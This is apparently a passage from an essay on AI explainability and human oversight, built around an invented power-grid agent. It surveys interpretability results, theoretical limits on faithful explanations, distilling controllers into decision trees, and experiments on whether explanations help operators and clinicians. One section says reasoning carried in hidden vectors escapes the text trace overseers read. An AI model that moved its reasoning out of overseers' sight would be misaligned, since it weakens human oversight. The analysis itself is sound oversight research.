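Sceptics doubt that any of this makes a whole model understandable. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts at Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. It also cites an estimate by Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, that people understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the leading models. Hilton's estimate doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata's 90%, since a researcher could know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they work together to produce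 an answer. Cammarata presents his essay as a working hypothesis and admits that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

Goodfire's follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives a rough idea of how many neurons an explanation would have to cover. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for each word or word fragment, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

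*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) puts the remaining 7.8% at 320 neurons per layer for each word or fragment. In a model with 40 layers, that would be 12,800 neurons. At Michie and Johnston's 18 discriminations per second, a person would need about 12 minutes to glance at them all, and the model might write hundreds of fragments before it acted. Even if every neuron had a clear name, an explanation that listed them would fall outside the human window, as a chess program's search does.

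Compact learned representations are harder to explain in larger models. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons had to be kept in each for its error to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons required fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models got larger, but the largest model still required about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

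The new results make it hard to argue that most neurons mix too many unrelated features to be interpreted, at least in the open models that researchers have studied. They don't rule out superposition in the shared vector that carries information between a language model's layers. That vector usually has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons, so features could overlap there even if each neuron represented only one. The results also come from image and language models, and may not hold for a grid controller trained by trial and error.

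### When compression finds what people would find

There is also a hopeful argument that compression should make networks easier to explain. With the tie closed and the gas plant off, the five flows on the invented grid are always 60%, 40%, 40%, 60% and 20% of the city's demand. A network that had to store the flows for thousands of evenings could save space by keeping only each evening's demand, which every operator understands. Perhaps training often leads a network to the same regularities people use.

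Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a general version of this hope explanatory optimism. The strong form holds that people can understand everything important about how a suitable kind of intelligence behaves, given enough time and good tools. The weak form holds that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider at least the weak form necessary for their field to succeed, but they offer no argument that it is true and leave open which kinds of intelligence it covers. The weak form would fail if networks relied heavily on alien concepts, the paper's term for concepts that can't be translated into human terms at all. They also note that zipping a document compresses it without making it easier to understand.

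Compression can fail to help even when every concept involved is familiar. Suppose a controller has to store the demand D, in megawatts, and the temperature T, in degrees Celsius. It could store these two numbers instead:

a = D/10 + T  
b = D/10 − T

At 300 MW and 2°C, a is 32 and b is 28. The controller can recover both original values, since half the sum of a and b is 30 and half their difference is 2. The mixed version takes up about as much space and loses no information, but operators have no word for a or b. Training does not favour the unmixed version unless something else about the network does.

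Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, state the condition under which compression helps. They divide the length of an explanation into two costs. Representation complexity is the cost of describing the model's parts and how they connect. Interpretation complexity is the cost of putting those parts into terms that people understand. Rewriting a model in a more compact form shortens the explanation only if

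decrease in representation complexity ≥ increase in interpretation complexity

Suppose a rewrite shortens a controller's description by 500 bits, but the new parts take 800 more bits to explain to an operator. The full explanation is then 300 bits longer. Breaking a model into ever simpler parts can also make it harder to explain, because the diagram of connections between the parts may become too large for anyone to follow.

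Gauderis and colleagues prove that compression always helps if the method for measuring length gives shorter codes to models that people find easier to interpret. In practice, researchers have to guess what people find easy and build that into the measure, for instance by favouring parts with few connections, so the guarantee depends on how accurate their guess is.

The compression may also be lossy, keeping what matters most to the chosen measure of accuracy and dropping the rest. A short description of the grid controller could be accurate on nearly every evening but omit what happens when the gas plant fails in a storm. An investigator would need a longer description, and a completely faithful one may have to be very long.

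### Reasoning that never becomes text

A language model that reasons in text has to turn each intermediate result into words. If it chooses from 100,000 possible words and word fragments, each choice carries at most about 17 bits. The vector it computes just before each choice might contain 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits, so most of what is in the vector is left out of the text.

Developers can avoid this bottleneck by feeding the vector back into the model as its next input. They can also run the same layers several times before the model writes anything, a design called a looped transformer. The model can then do more computation per word, and it may be able to represent several unfinished ideas without choosing between them.

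The overseer loses at least part of the reasoning trace because long calculations no longer have to pass through the text. An investigator would have to decode the vectors instead, and any overlapping features would make that harder.

Anthropic's Jacobian lens is one tool for this. It estimates which words a model's internal activations make it more likely to produce, by averaging the effects of small changes to those activations over many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably reveals intermediate results the model uses in its reasoning, but they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary. The lens produces words, so it is poorly suited to concepts that have no word.

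It is hard to say how many agents already reason this way. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) mentions looped transformers in passing as if they were already the norm, but also notes that the leading laboratories don't publish their models' designs. GPT-6 Astra still writes reasoning traces, but an outsider can't tell from a short trace whether the model had little to work out or worked it out in its vectors.

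## How much performance must be given up for a complete explanation?

The grid company could run the grid on a short list of rules instead of a network that nobody can read. The rules would be a complete explanation of how the system behaves. The company would lose something only if the rules ran the grid worse than the network did. Some researchers have tried to prove that such a loss is unavoidable, and others have measured it by building both kinds of system and comparing them.

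### Four conditions that cannot all hold

In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove that four conditions can't all hold at once: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is short, and the explanation is completely faithful. Because an AI may choose its outputs partly at random, a completely faithful explanation in their proof has to let someone compute the probability of every possible output.

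They measure performance by loss, which depends on the probability the AI gave to the right output. A probability of 1/2 means a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1/1,024 means a loss of 10 bits. For complexity they use conditional Kolmogorov complexity, C(y | x), the length of the shortest program that produces the right output y from the input x. With all lengths in bits, their inequality is:

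loss + explanation length + 2 log₂(explanation length + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

The constant c is the same for every AI. A second version of the inequality replaces the terms with their averages over many inputs.

The proof makes the explanation part of a program. Suppose an engineer wants to send a colleague the right output for an input they both have. The engineer sends the explanation, from which the colleague can compute the AI's probabilities, and then a code for the output, with shorter codes for more probable outputs. If four outputs have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the codes could be 0, 10, 110 and 111, so each code is as long as the loss for that output. The explanation, the code and a fixed decoding routine together make a program that produces the right output from the input. This program can't be shorter than the shortest such program, whose length is C(y | x), so the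 length of the explanation plus the loss must be roughly C(y | x) or more. The logarithmic term covers the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends, and c covers the fixed routines.

For example, if an output has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the AI has a loss of 500 bits, then, ignoring the constant, the explanation and the logarithmic term must supply the other 9,500 bits. The logarithmic term supplies about 26, which leaves 9,474 for the explanation. At 7 bits per character, that is about 1,350 characters, or roughly a minute's reading. Much of real English is predictable, though, so it carries fewer bits per character. At one bit per character, a common estimate, the explanation would need about 9,500 characters and take around seven minutes to read, which an auditor could easily manage for one decision.

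A complete explanation of a whole system can be too long for a person to read in practice. A model's code and weights are a completely faithful explanation of it, but a small language model with 7 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 56 billion bits. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person could read about 4 billion bits a year without a break, so reading the weights once would take about 14 years.

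The theorem has much less to do with a single decision by the agent on the invented grid. Suppose the agent can open one of the five lines, call on the gas plant or do nothing. Picking one of seven commands takes fewer than 3 bits, so the inequality allows an explanation of almost no length. "At these readings, the agent always opens the tie" would be completely faithful in the theorem's sense, although it gives no reason. (Engineers can count the controller's internal numbers as part of its output, and the theorem then covers those too.)

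An explanation of the whole controller has to cover many situations, so its length depends on how much pattern there is in the task. If the right commands for a million situations followed no pattern, listing them would take about 2.8 million bits, or 400,000 characters, the length of a 70,000-word book. A few hundred characters would be enough if the commands all followed from six rules.

### What the theorem leaves open

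Suzuki and Wang use shortness as a stand-in for interpretability, which they don't define, on the grounds that people can't interpret an explanation too long to read. They argue that long but regular explanations are no exception, because a short program can replace them. For example, one line of code can write "01" a million times. This reasoning is sound, but how long is too long depends on the reader. Specialists can work through the 472-page report on the 2025 blackout, which comes to about 10 million bits at 3,000 characters a page, but an operator with two minutes would struggle to finish one page.

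A short explanation isn't necessarily easy to understand either. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation's complexity as the mental effort needed to understand it, but finds that the formulas researchers use for complexity actually measure the explanation's size.

The constant c matters more than it appears to in the worked example. It is negative, so it weakens the bound, and in the proof it includes three times the length of the program that interprets the explanation. If that program were only 400 bytes (3,200 bits) long, the constant would cancel 9,600 bits, and the example would no longer require any explanation. This makes sense because an explanation can be short if its reader already knows a lot. For example, "open whichever line reduces the worst overload" is enough for an engineer who can calculate the flows. The theorem therefore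 sets a meaningful limit only when the complexity of the outputs far exceeds what the reader already knows.

Nobody can tell from the theorem whether a particular agent is in that position. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and Suzuki and Wang concede that there is little hope of computing the average they need in practice. They hypothesize instead that a short program for writing well probably doesn't exist, because computers wrote poor text until large language models arrived. That is plausible for language, but the history of text generation isn't evidence about whether a short program could control a power grid well.

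Randomness also makes data more complex without making an AI harder to explain. A record of 10,000 fair coin tosses has a complexity of about 10,000 bits, but "each toss has a probability of one half" completely explains the best possible predictor. The inequality still holds because even that predictor has a loss of 10,000 bits. Under the theorem, an explanation must be long only when complexity exceeds the unavoidable loss.

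Suzuki and Wang prove that this gap can be arbitrarily large. In their example, the right output is always the same long, patternless string, so an AI can get it right every time, but only by storing the string. The proof is correct, but such an environment is more like a list of passwords than a power grid. The gap is generally large only when the environment's regularities take a long time to describe.

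The theorem also leaves out running time. A short program could play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation, so perfect chess is simple in this sense, but no computer could finish the search. A task can therefore have a short, complete explanation that is useless in practice. A company may also be able to use a short, readable program instead of a network if it can spend more computing time on each decision.

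The last limit of Suzuki and Wang's theorem is that it covers only completely faithful explanations, which few overseers need. Suzuki and Wang also recommend explaining the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for its use, and designing governance on the assumption that explanations will always be incomplete. Their theorem leaves room for a simpler AI that performs nearly as well. They construct a case in which an AI comes arbitrarily close to the best possible performance with an explanation far shorter than a full description of its environment.

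### Simpler functions and larger models

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the AI, and asks how small its error can be at each level of complexity, measured by the length of the function's shortest program. An explanation significantly simpler than the AI must differ from it on some inputs, because if the two agreed everywhere, they would be the same function and have the same shortest program.

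Rao also shows that, for functions in which a small change in the inputs can cause only a limited change in the output, the complexity of an explanation can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving the permitted error can multiply the required length by about 32 with five inputs and by about a million with twenty. Explanations that cover only a limited range of situations, such as evenings when demand is between 280 and 320 MW, can be much simpler.

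These results compare the explanation with the existing AI, so they don't rule out a different, simpler AI that does the same job equally well. A network may have learned complicated behavior that its task doesn't require, such as the grid agent's response to cold evenings. A company that replaced the network with rules could leave that behavior out without losing performance.

Rao argues that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret and negligible error together, and that some current proposals implicitly demand all three. The European rules on explaining decisions do not, because they ask for a concise account rather than a complete one. A regulator can also give up unrestricted capabilities by limiting which systems may run a control room.

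Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, reaches a similar conclusion without the mathematics. Too much information overwhelms people, so the length of a useful explanation is limited, while models keep growing. A 300-word explanation of a model with a billion weights has to cover about 3 million weights per word, and this rises to about 300 million per word for a model with 100 billion weights. Explanations therefore lose more detail as models grow, although a picture can sometimes convey more than text.

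Sarkar mentions the hypothesis that a large network may contain a much smaller one that performs equally well, in which case counting weights exaggerates the problem. Sarkar also thinks it matters less than it seems if explanation lags behind model development, since most uses of AI are mundane and people often find a model useful long before anyone can explain it. This argument offers little reassurance for control rooms, and Sarkar accepts that explanation is key where errors have serious consequences.

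### Rudin's case for readable models

In her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that people were accepting opaque models without gaining anything in return, and that a model need not be less accurate to be interpretable. She found that complex models often perform no better than simple ones when the data consist of meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure, and an analyst has prepared them well.

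Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. COMPAS can draw on more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules based only on age, sex and the number of past offences predicts new arrests about as accurately. One of the rules predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three past offences.

Rudin also objected to post-hoc explanations on principle. She argued that an explanation completely faithful to an opaque model could replace the model, while any other explanation must be wrong about some cases, and the reader can't tell which. She proposed that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable one performs equally well.

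Part of her argument is that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and that a large enough collection of good models probably includes a simple one. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Rudin and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason for this. When outcomes are noisy, analysts tend to choose simpler kinds of model to avoid fitting the noise, and a larger share of the models of those kinds perform about equally well. Whether someone will be arrested again depends on many things missing from the data, so even a huge model can't predict it much more accurately than three rules can.

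This is compatible with Suzuki and Wang's theorem. Noise makes the outcomes more complex, but it also adds to the unavoidable loss, so the explanation can stay short. Rudin's argument is weaker when the data are pixels or free text, where a single input means little. Her group has built image classifiers that explain a decision by showing similar parts of earlier pictures, but a neural network still determines what counts as similar.

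### Turning a controller into a tree

A controller differs from a model that predicts arrests, because each of its actions changes the situations it meets next. If engineers already have a learned controller, they can try to extract a readable one from it. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, did this on a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. The controller's actions change the connections inside the substations, which reroutes power much as opening the tie does. They worked in five steps:

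1. They trained a neural network by reinforcement learning for 200,000 steps, with 219 possible actions. They skipped calm periods so that it practised on difficult ones.
2. They ran the trained network and recorded only situations in which some line carried more than 85% of its limit.
3. For each situation, they drew three actions at random according to the network's own probabilities, and stored them with the grid's readings.
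4. They fitted a decision tree to these examples. The fitting program looks for the yes-or-no question that best separates the actions, splits the examples by the answer, and repeats the process within each group. They allowed the tree at most 100 final groups, or leaves, each of which prescribes one action.
5. They put the tree in charge of the grid in place of the network, and tested both on 100 new episodes of up to three weeks.

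The last step is essential because a tree can agree with the network in nearly every recorded situation and still fail. One different action may lead to situations the network never encountered. A common remedy is to let the tree run the grid, find out what the network would have done in the situations the tree reaches, add those examples to the data, and fit the tree again.

Finding a short program takes a different kind of search. Engineers define the pieces it may contain, such as readings, comparisons and actions. Software then tries many combinations, keeps those that behave most like the network, and adjusts their thresholds in a simulator. A program can test whether two flows add up to more than 300 MW in one line. A tree of this kind can't do arithmetic, so it has to approximate the answer with many questions about each flow separately. Verma and colleagues extracted programs in this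 way for a simulated racing car in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The programs could drive more smoothly than the neural network and performed better on unfamiliar tracks.

Dmitruka and Freivalds' tree did better than the network it came from. It kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of the 100 episodes, compared with 37 for the network and 3 for an agent that did nothing. They also fitted a random forest of 100 trees, which did not keep the grid running any longer than the single tree, even though it contained 190,628 questions and leaves compared with the single tree's 199.

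They suggest several reasons why the tree did better. The network's training was incomplete, and it still chose partly at random between actions with similar probabilities, while the tree always took the same action in the same situation. The task may also have been simpler than the number of actions implied, since the network relied heavily on two of them, so the tree mainly had to learn when to use each.

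This doesn't prove that extracting a tree never reduces performance. In another group's tests on the same kind of grid, an ordinary network completed 78.6% of episodes that lasted about four weeks. The set-ups differ, but a tree extracted from a stronger network might have performed worse than that network. The tree also briefly pushed one line above 120% of its limit in an episode that it completed, so completing an episode doesn't mean that the grid was safe throughout. Dmitruka and Freivalds recommend adding hard safety limits and don't regard the tree as certified for use.

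The tree isn't a faithful explanation of the network either. Its preferred action matched the network's in 78.3% of test situations. The network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree relied mainly on how the substations were connected. An auditor who used the tree to explain the network's actions would often get the wrong reason. The company therefore has a complete explanation only if it lets the tree run the grid.

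Even then, the explanation takes some reading. An operator could trace a single decision by going through at most 18 questions one by one. To understand the whole tree, an auditor would need to study 99 questions and 100 leaves, which is far more than anyone can keep in mind but would take less than a few days.

### A rule that beats the networks

Engineers can also write the rule themselves instead of using a neural network. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) compares such a rule with learned controllers on the 14-substation grid. The rule-based agent, Greedy, waits until a line reaches 95% of its limit. It then simulates every permitted action one step ahead and takes the one that leaves the most heavily loaded line with the lowest load.

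Greedy completed 100% of the test episodes, compared with 78.6% for the ordinary network and 94.0% for a version that combined the best settings from all the experiments. The two sentences that describe Greedy are a complete explanation of it for anyone who has the simulator.

On the invented grid, an agent like Greedy would compare these results:

| Action | Load on the fullest line, as a share of its limit |
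|---|---|
| Do nothing | 113% |
| Open West–North | 188% |
| Keep the tie closed and call on the gas plant | 100% |
| Open the tie | 94% |

It would open the tie, and the table could appear on the operator's screen as the explanation. An auditor could also see that the rule compares only loads and so ignores the city's less secure supply. With a network, someone would have to find that omission by experiment.

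However, Greedy needed about 370 milliseconds per decision, compared with 2 for the network. That hardly matters in a simulation with five-minute steps, but the time grows with the number of actions. Greedy had 133 actions to choose from and took about 2.8 milliseconds for each. At that speed, choosing from 50,000 would take more than two minutes, and each action takes longer to simulate on a larger grid. Engineers therefore cut the list, often to 1 or 2% of the possible actions, which may remove some useful ones. Greedy also looks only one step ahead, so it can miss an action that helps later.

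These agents all did badly when Van der Sar and colleagues added an opponent that disconnects lines, and none completed an episode. Greedy survived 9.0% of the time steps, and the network with the best combination of settings survived 8.6%. Van der Sar and colleagues mention earlier work in which losing certain lines left the grid almost impossible to operate, so this test may not be a good way to compare how well the two kinds of agent cope with attacks. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (De Mol, Barbieri and colleagues, 2025), two greedy agents did well on a five-substation grid with an opponent but survived only 7.7% and 7.4% of the time steps in another setting.

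The best learned agents on the 14-substation grid also rely on simulation or hand-written rules. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) built a controller modelled on AlphaZero, which searches through sequences of actions before acting. It survived 98.4% of the time steps, compared with 91.8% for a tuned network without search. They didn't test it against Greedy. In *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of benchmark tasks for learned grid controllers, a plain network had a survival rate of 74%. Adding simple hand-written rules raised the rate to 97% or 99%, depending on the rules.

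| Study | More readable agent | Learned agent | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Sar and colleagues | Greedy rule: 100% | Tuned network: 94.0% | Episodes completed |
| Dmitruka and Freivalds | Extracted tree: 59% | Partly trained network: 37% | Episodes completed |
| Zetto and colleagues | None tested | Network with search: 98.4% | Time steps survived |
| *RL2Grid* | None listed | Network with heuristics: 97–99% | Survival rate |

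The studies used different episodes and settings, so comparisons are safest within a row. In both rows that include a readable agent, that agent did better than the learned one.

Zetto and colleagues suggest that the "intelligence" in grid control may lie more in the search and the physics-based rules than in what the network learns. When they removed the learned guidance from the search, the controller still survived about 90% of the time steps. They also found that the controller learned fastest when it received only the line loads. Similarly, van der Sar and colleagues found that their ordinary network completed 92.8% of episodes with only the loads, compared with 78.6% with more readings. Using only the loads also makes a controller easier to explain, because the explanation has fewer inputs to cover.

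Search isn't automatically readable, though. An AlphaZero-style controller can run up to 250 simulations for a decision, many of them several actions deep, which makes its search as hard for an operator to follow as a chess program's.

### Where the price is low, high or unknown

A complete explanation requires giving up little performance when a decision rests on a few meaningful inputs and the outcome is noisy. This covers many predictions about people, such as whether a borrower will repay or a patient will return to hospital. The same is true when engineers have an accurate simulator and a short list of possible actions, as they do on the 14-substation grid. A company that uses an opaque system for such work should be able to say what it gains by doing so.

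A complete explanation requires giving up a lot of performance on language and images, because no short program comes close to a large network at reading a photograph or understanding what a patient writes. An agent that renews prescriptions has to do both. Its developers could limit the loss by having a network turn the photograph and the answers into a form with fixed fields, such as drug, dose and allergies, and letting a list of rules decide from the form. The rules would completely explain the decision made from the form, but not how the network filled it in. If the network read 50 mg as 500 mg, the explanation would accurately describe a decision based on the wrong dose.

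Nobody yet knows how much performance an operator would lose by insisting on a readable controller for a large grid. Simulating every action takes too long on such grids, and Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that their result doesn't show that extraction works on larger networks. Learned controllers, usually with the help of hand-written rules, have won several of the competitions held on bigger simulated grids, but according to Zetto and colleagues, expert systems with no reinforcement learning have also finished in the top three several times. Readable controllers are therefore at least competitive on these grids.

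Researchers have studied chemical plants and factories even less. Standard automatic control couldn't run the ENEOS distillation column, but a decision tree extracted from the learned controller might. Bezold and colleagues' compressor controller saved 4% of energy in their test. If a tree kept three quarters of that saving, the factory would give up about 1% of its compressor energy to have a controller that people could read. Engineers could measure the actual loss by running the tree and the original controller on the same recorded days.

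## Do explanations make human overseers better at their job?

Researchers have tested many times whether explanations help overseers, mostly with systems that advise a person before a decision, and have found a very small average benefit. People who want agents to explain themselves usually assume that overseers who know an agent's reasons will catch more of its mistakes, but an explanation improves oversight only if somebody reads it and then makes a better decision.

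### Trust is the wrong measure

Researchers can assess oversight by measuring how often operators accept an agent's wrong decisions (over-reliance) and reject its correct ones (under-reliance). They often ask people whether they trust the system instead, but this is less useful because an operator can trust a bad agent.

Accuracy can also be misleading. Suppose the grid company shows an operator 200 recorded situations, and the agent was right in 180 of them. The operator decides first, then sees the agent's decision and can switch to it. In 40 situations, the agent was right and the operator's first answer was wrong. In another 10, the operator's first answer was right and the agent was wrong.

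| | Accepts the agent's correct decision (of 40) | Rejects its wrong decision (of 10) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 30 | 4 | 87% |
| With explanations | 38 | 1 | 89.5% |
| Approves everything | 40 | 0 | 90% |

In this invented trial, explanations raise the operator's accuracy because the agent is usually right and the operator agrees with it more often. But the operator catches only one of the agent's errors with explanations, compared with four without them. An operator who approved everything would have the highest accuracy but catch no errors.

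*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured this kind of behaviour. Ten reported how often people switched to correct advice after a wrong first answer, and nine reported how often they kept a correct first answer despite wrong advice. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so they provide little evidence about people who do the job for a living.

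Most such experiments also show participants every case, whereas the overseer of an autonomous agent first has to notice that a decision needs attention and then decide whether to reverse it.

### Small average effects

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measures effects by Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by how widely individual results vary. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

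Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Adding explanations made no significant difference. The team did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people (g = −0.54), but did better than either alone when the people were better (g = 0.46). In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. With bird pictures, the people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. They suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

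A company usually gives an agent an expert's job because it expects the agent to do it better, so the hotel reviews are the closer comparison. But an overseer may be there to catch a rare disaster, and catching one hardly changes average accuracy.

A newer synthesis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), combined 27 articles on classification tasks. People who had an AI's predictions with explanations did better than people with no help, by 0.52 on a similar scale. They did only 0.09 better than people who had the predictions alone, the comparison that isolates the effect of explanations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with explanations would beat about 54% of those who had only the predictions, where 50% would mean no benefit.

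Even that figure may be too high, because the largest benefits came from the most flawed experiments. Without them, it fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The kind of explanation made no significant difference. Haag covered only accuracy, so explanations could still have saved or wasted time.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) offers a more hopeful reading of the 74 papers behind the 2024 synthesis. Only 10 of them had tested people who were told the right answer after each case. When people had explanations but no such feedback, human–AI teams did worse than the better of the person and the AI alone (g = −0.31). Teams with both tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.3), though the uncertainty range includes zero. Perhaps people need to see how decisions turn out before they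 can learn which explanations to believe.

No experiment in the set varied the feedback, so other differences between the experiments could be responsible. Feedback is also incomplete in real work. The grid operator soon sees whether opening the tie cleared the overload, but not what would have happened with the gas plant. A physician who reviews a renewed prescription may never hear from the patient.

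### Air traffic controllers

Researchers have tested explanations with professional air traffic controllers, whose work is close to control-room work. In the European MAHALO project, 36 controllers in two countries received advice on how to keep aircraft apart, shown as a simple line on the display, a fuller diagram, or the diagram with text. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that the amount of explanation had no overall effect on the controllers' responses. They responded better to advice that matched the distance they liked to keep between aircraft. This is a little worrying, because advice can match a controller's preference and still be wrong.

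A related project, ARTIMATION, gave 11 controllers and 10 students an hour of similar tasks. They saw the chosen solution alone, a heat map of possible solutions, or the reasons presented as a story. The controllers were less optimistic than the students that the visual explanations would improve performance. Participants thought explanations were more useful for planning than for urgent work. Cocchioni and colleagues write that when time is short, controllers generally want any workable solution and don't want to dig through layers of information.

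*Effect of ATC Automation Transparency on Acceptance of Resolution Advisories* tested two displays on 16 participants and found no significant difference in workload or in how often people accepted the advice. But with so few people, only a large difference would have shown up, and both displays revealed the system's reasoning in some form.

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to the overseer's job by having controllers watch two agents run a simulated sector. Hawk follows rules and chooses one instruction at a time, while Falcon plans for all the aircraft together. The display marked the other aircraft that had constrained each decision and also showed Falcon's plans.

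The controllers could use this to find mistakes. Hawk had treated one aircraft as a danger to another because it was catching up at 12 knots, which the controllers dismissed as "basically nothing". At that speed it gains one nautical mile in five minutes, and aircraft at similar heights must stay five nautical miles apart. In another case, the controllers couldn't work out why Hawk was still steering an aircraft that could have returned to its own navigation. Falcon's fuller display was "a lot to interpret". These findings are preliminary, and Procter and colleagues didn't count how many errors controllers caught with and without the display.

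*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes another air traffic agent, with a replay tool that links each conflict between aircraft to the strategy the agent chose. The tool is intended for training and later review, and the paper argues that so much detail would be an unnecessary burden during routine work. This is a design judgement, not a measurement, but it fits what the controllers in the other projects wanted.

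### Grid operators

*Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) sets out the research plan of AI4REALNET, a European project that aims to develop AI to work with human operators of power grids, railways and air traffic. The plan includes contrastive explanations, scores for the importance of each input, visual displays, and ways for operators and AI to learn from each other. It is sensible, but it doesn't show that operators catch more errors with such explanations.

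Explaining an AI's weaknesses might suit control rooms better than explaining its individual decisions. Berger and colleagues cite an experiment by Rieger and others (2025) in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved joint performance when people had to control a changing process. A grid operator may find "This agent has rarely seen a failed gas plant during a storm" more useful than the reasons for tonight's switching, because the operator then knows when to check the agent more closely.

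### Clinicians

The medical evidence is mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, includes 13 studies of AI explanations. Clinicians' performance improved in five, stayed the same in six and got worse in two. Wrong advice from an AI lowered performance much more consistently.

Some experiments have found that explanations help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, describes one that used the right measure, which is how well clinicians agree with correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. Clinicians did better overall with explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports that an AI's suggested insulin doses alone were of little help to clinicians, but that suggestions with explanations made the clinicians' doses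 more accurate. But clinicians saw the explanation only after considering the same case twice, so part of the improvement may have come from looking at the case again.

Explanations may have worked for insulin dosing because a clinician can check the reason for a dose against the patient's chart and their own knowledge of diabetes. A highlighted patch on a picture or a list of influential inputs often gives the reader nothing to check.

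### How reasons can make decisions worse

An explanation can persuade people whether or not the decision is right. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays with an AI's help, and explanations in words led them to rely on it too much. On the invented grid, the message "Tie opened to relieve South–City" would look equally reassuring if the overload were only a false reading from a faulty meter.

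Explanations can also make people reject good advice. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) tested this at a public employment service in the EU. Counsellors judged whether newly unemployed people would still be out of work a year later. A model rated each person's risk of this as low, medium or high, and the counsellor could change the rating. At three job centres, 77 counsellors saw only the rating and its score. At three others, 79 also saw the six inputs that had most influenced the rating, calculated with SHAP.

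The model associated a college education with a higher risk, while the counsellors tended to believe the reverse. Wan and colleagues looked at 5,728 cases that the model had rated high risk and compared the final judgments with what later happened. When education wasn't among the listed reasons, the counsellors with explanations were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those without. The gap was 10.4 points wider when education was listed.

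Most of the extra loss came from cases where counsellors overruled the model. Seeing the disputed reason may have drawn their attention away from everything else about the person. An operator who believes nobody should disconnect a healthy line on a busy evening could react the same way to a correct explanation for opening the tie.

Because the experiment assigned whole job centres to each group and there were only six, other differences between centres could account for part of the result. The counsellors also never learned how their cases turned out. A clash with a person's belief isn't always harmful, since that belief may be correct. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend concentrating explanations on cases where controller and system disagree. That seems right when the controller can settle the disagreement by looking at the same traffic as the system, but riskier when the screen shows only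 a list of inputs.

Some methods reduce over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis list second opinions and "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice, for example by having them give their own answer first. Both take time, and an overseer may have little.

### 288 decisions a day

Suppose the grid agent makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, and each explanation takes two minutes to read. Reading them all would take 9.6 hours a day, or 40% of every shift in a control room with three eight-hour shifts. With three such agents, the reading would take 28.8 hours a day.

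The operator could read explanations only for decisions that change something, which would take 20 minutes a day if there were ten of them. But the other 278 are decisions to do nothing, and some may be wrong. If the controller that responds to cold failed to act on an overload on a warm evening, the operator would not see an explanation.

Companies can also sample decisions at random or set alarms. Suppose one decision in 1,000 is wrong, which is about two a week, and an alarm flags 90% of wrong decisions and 5% of correct ones. Suppose also that the reader recognises every error, which is optimistic.

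| What people read | Reading time per day | Share of errors found | What goes unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every explanation | 9.6 hours | All | Nothing, if attention never lapses |
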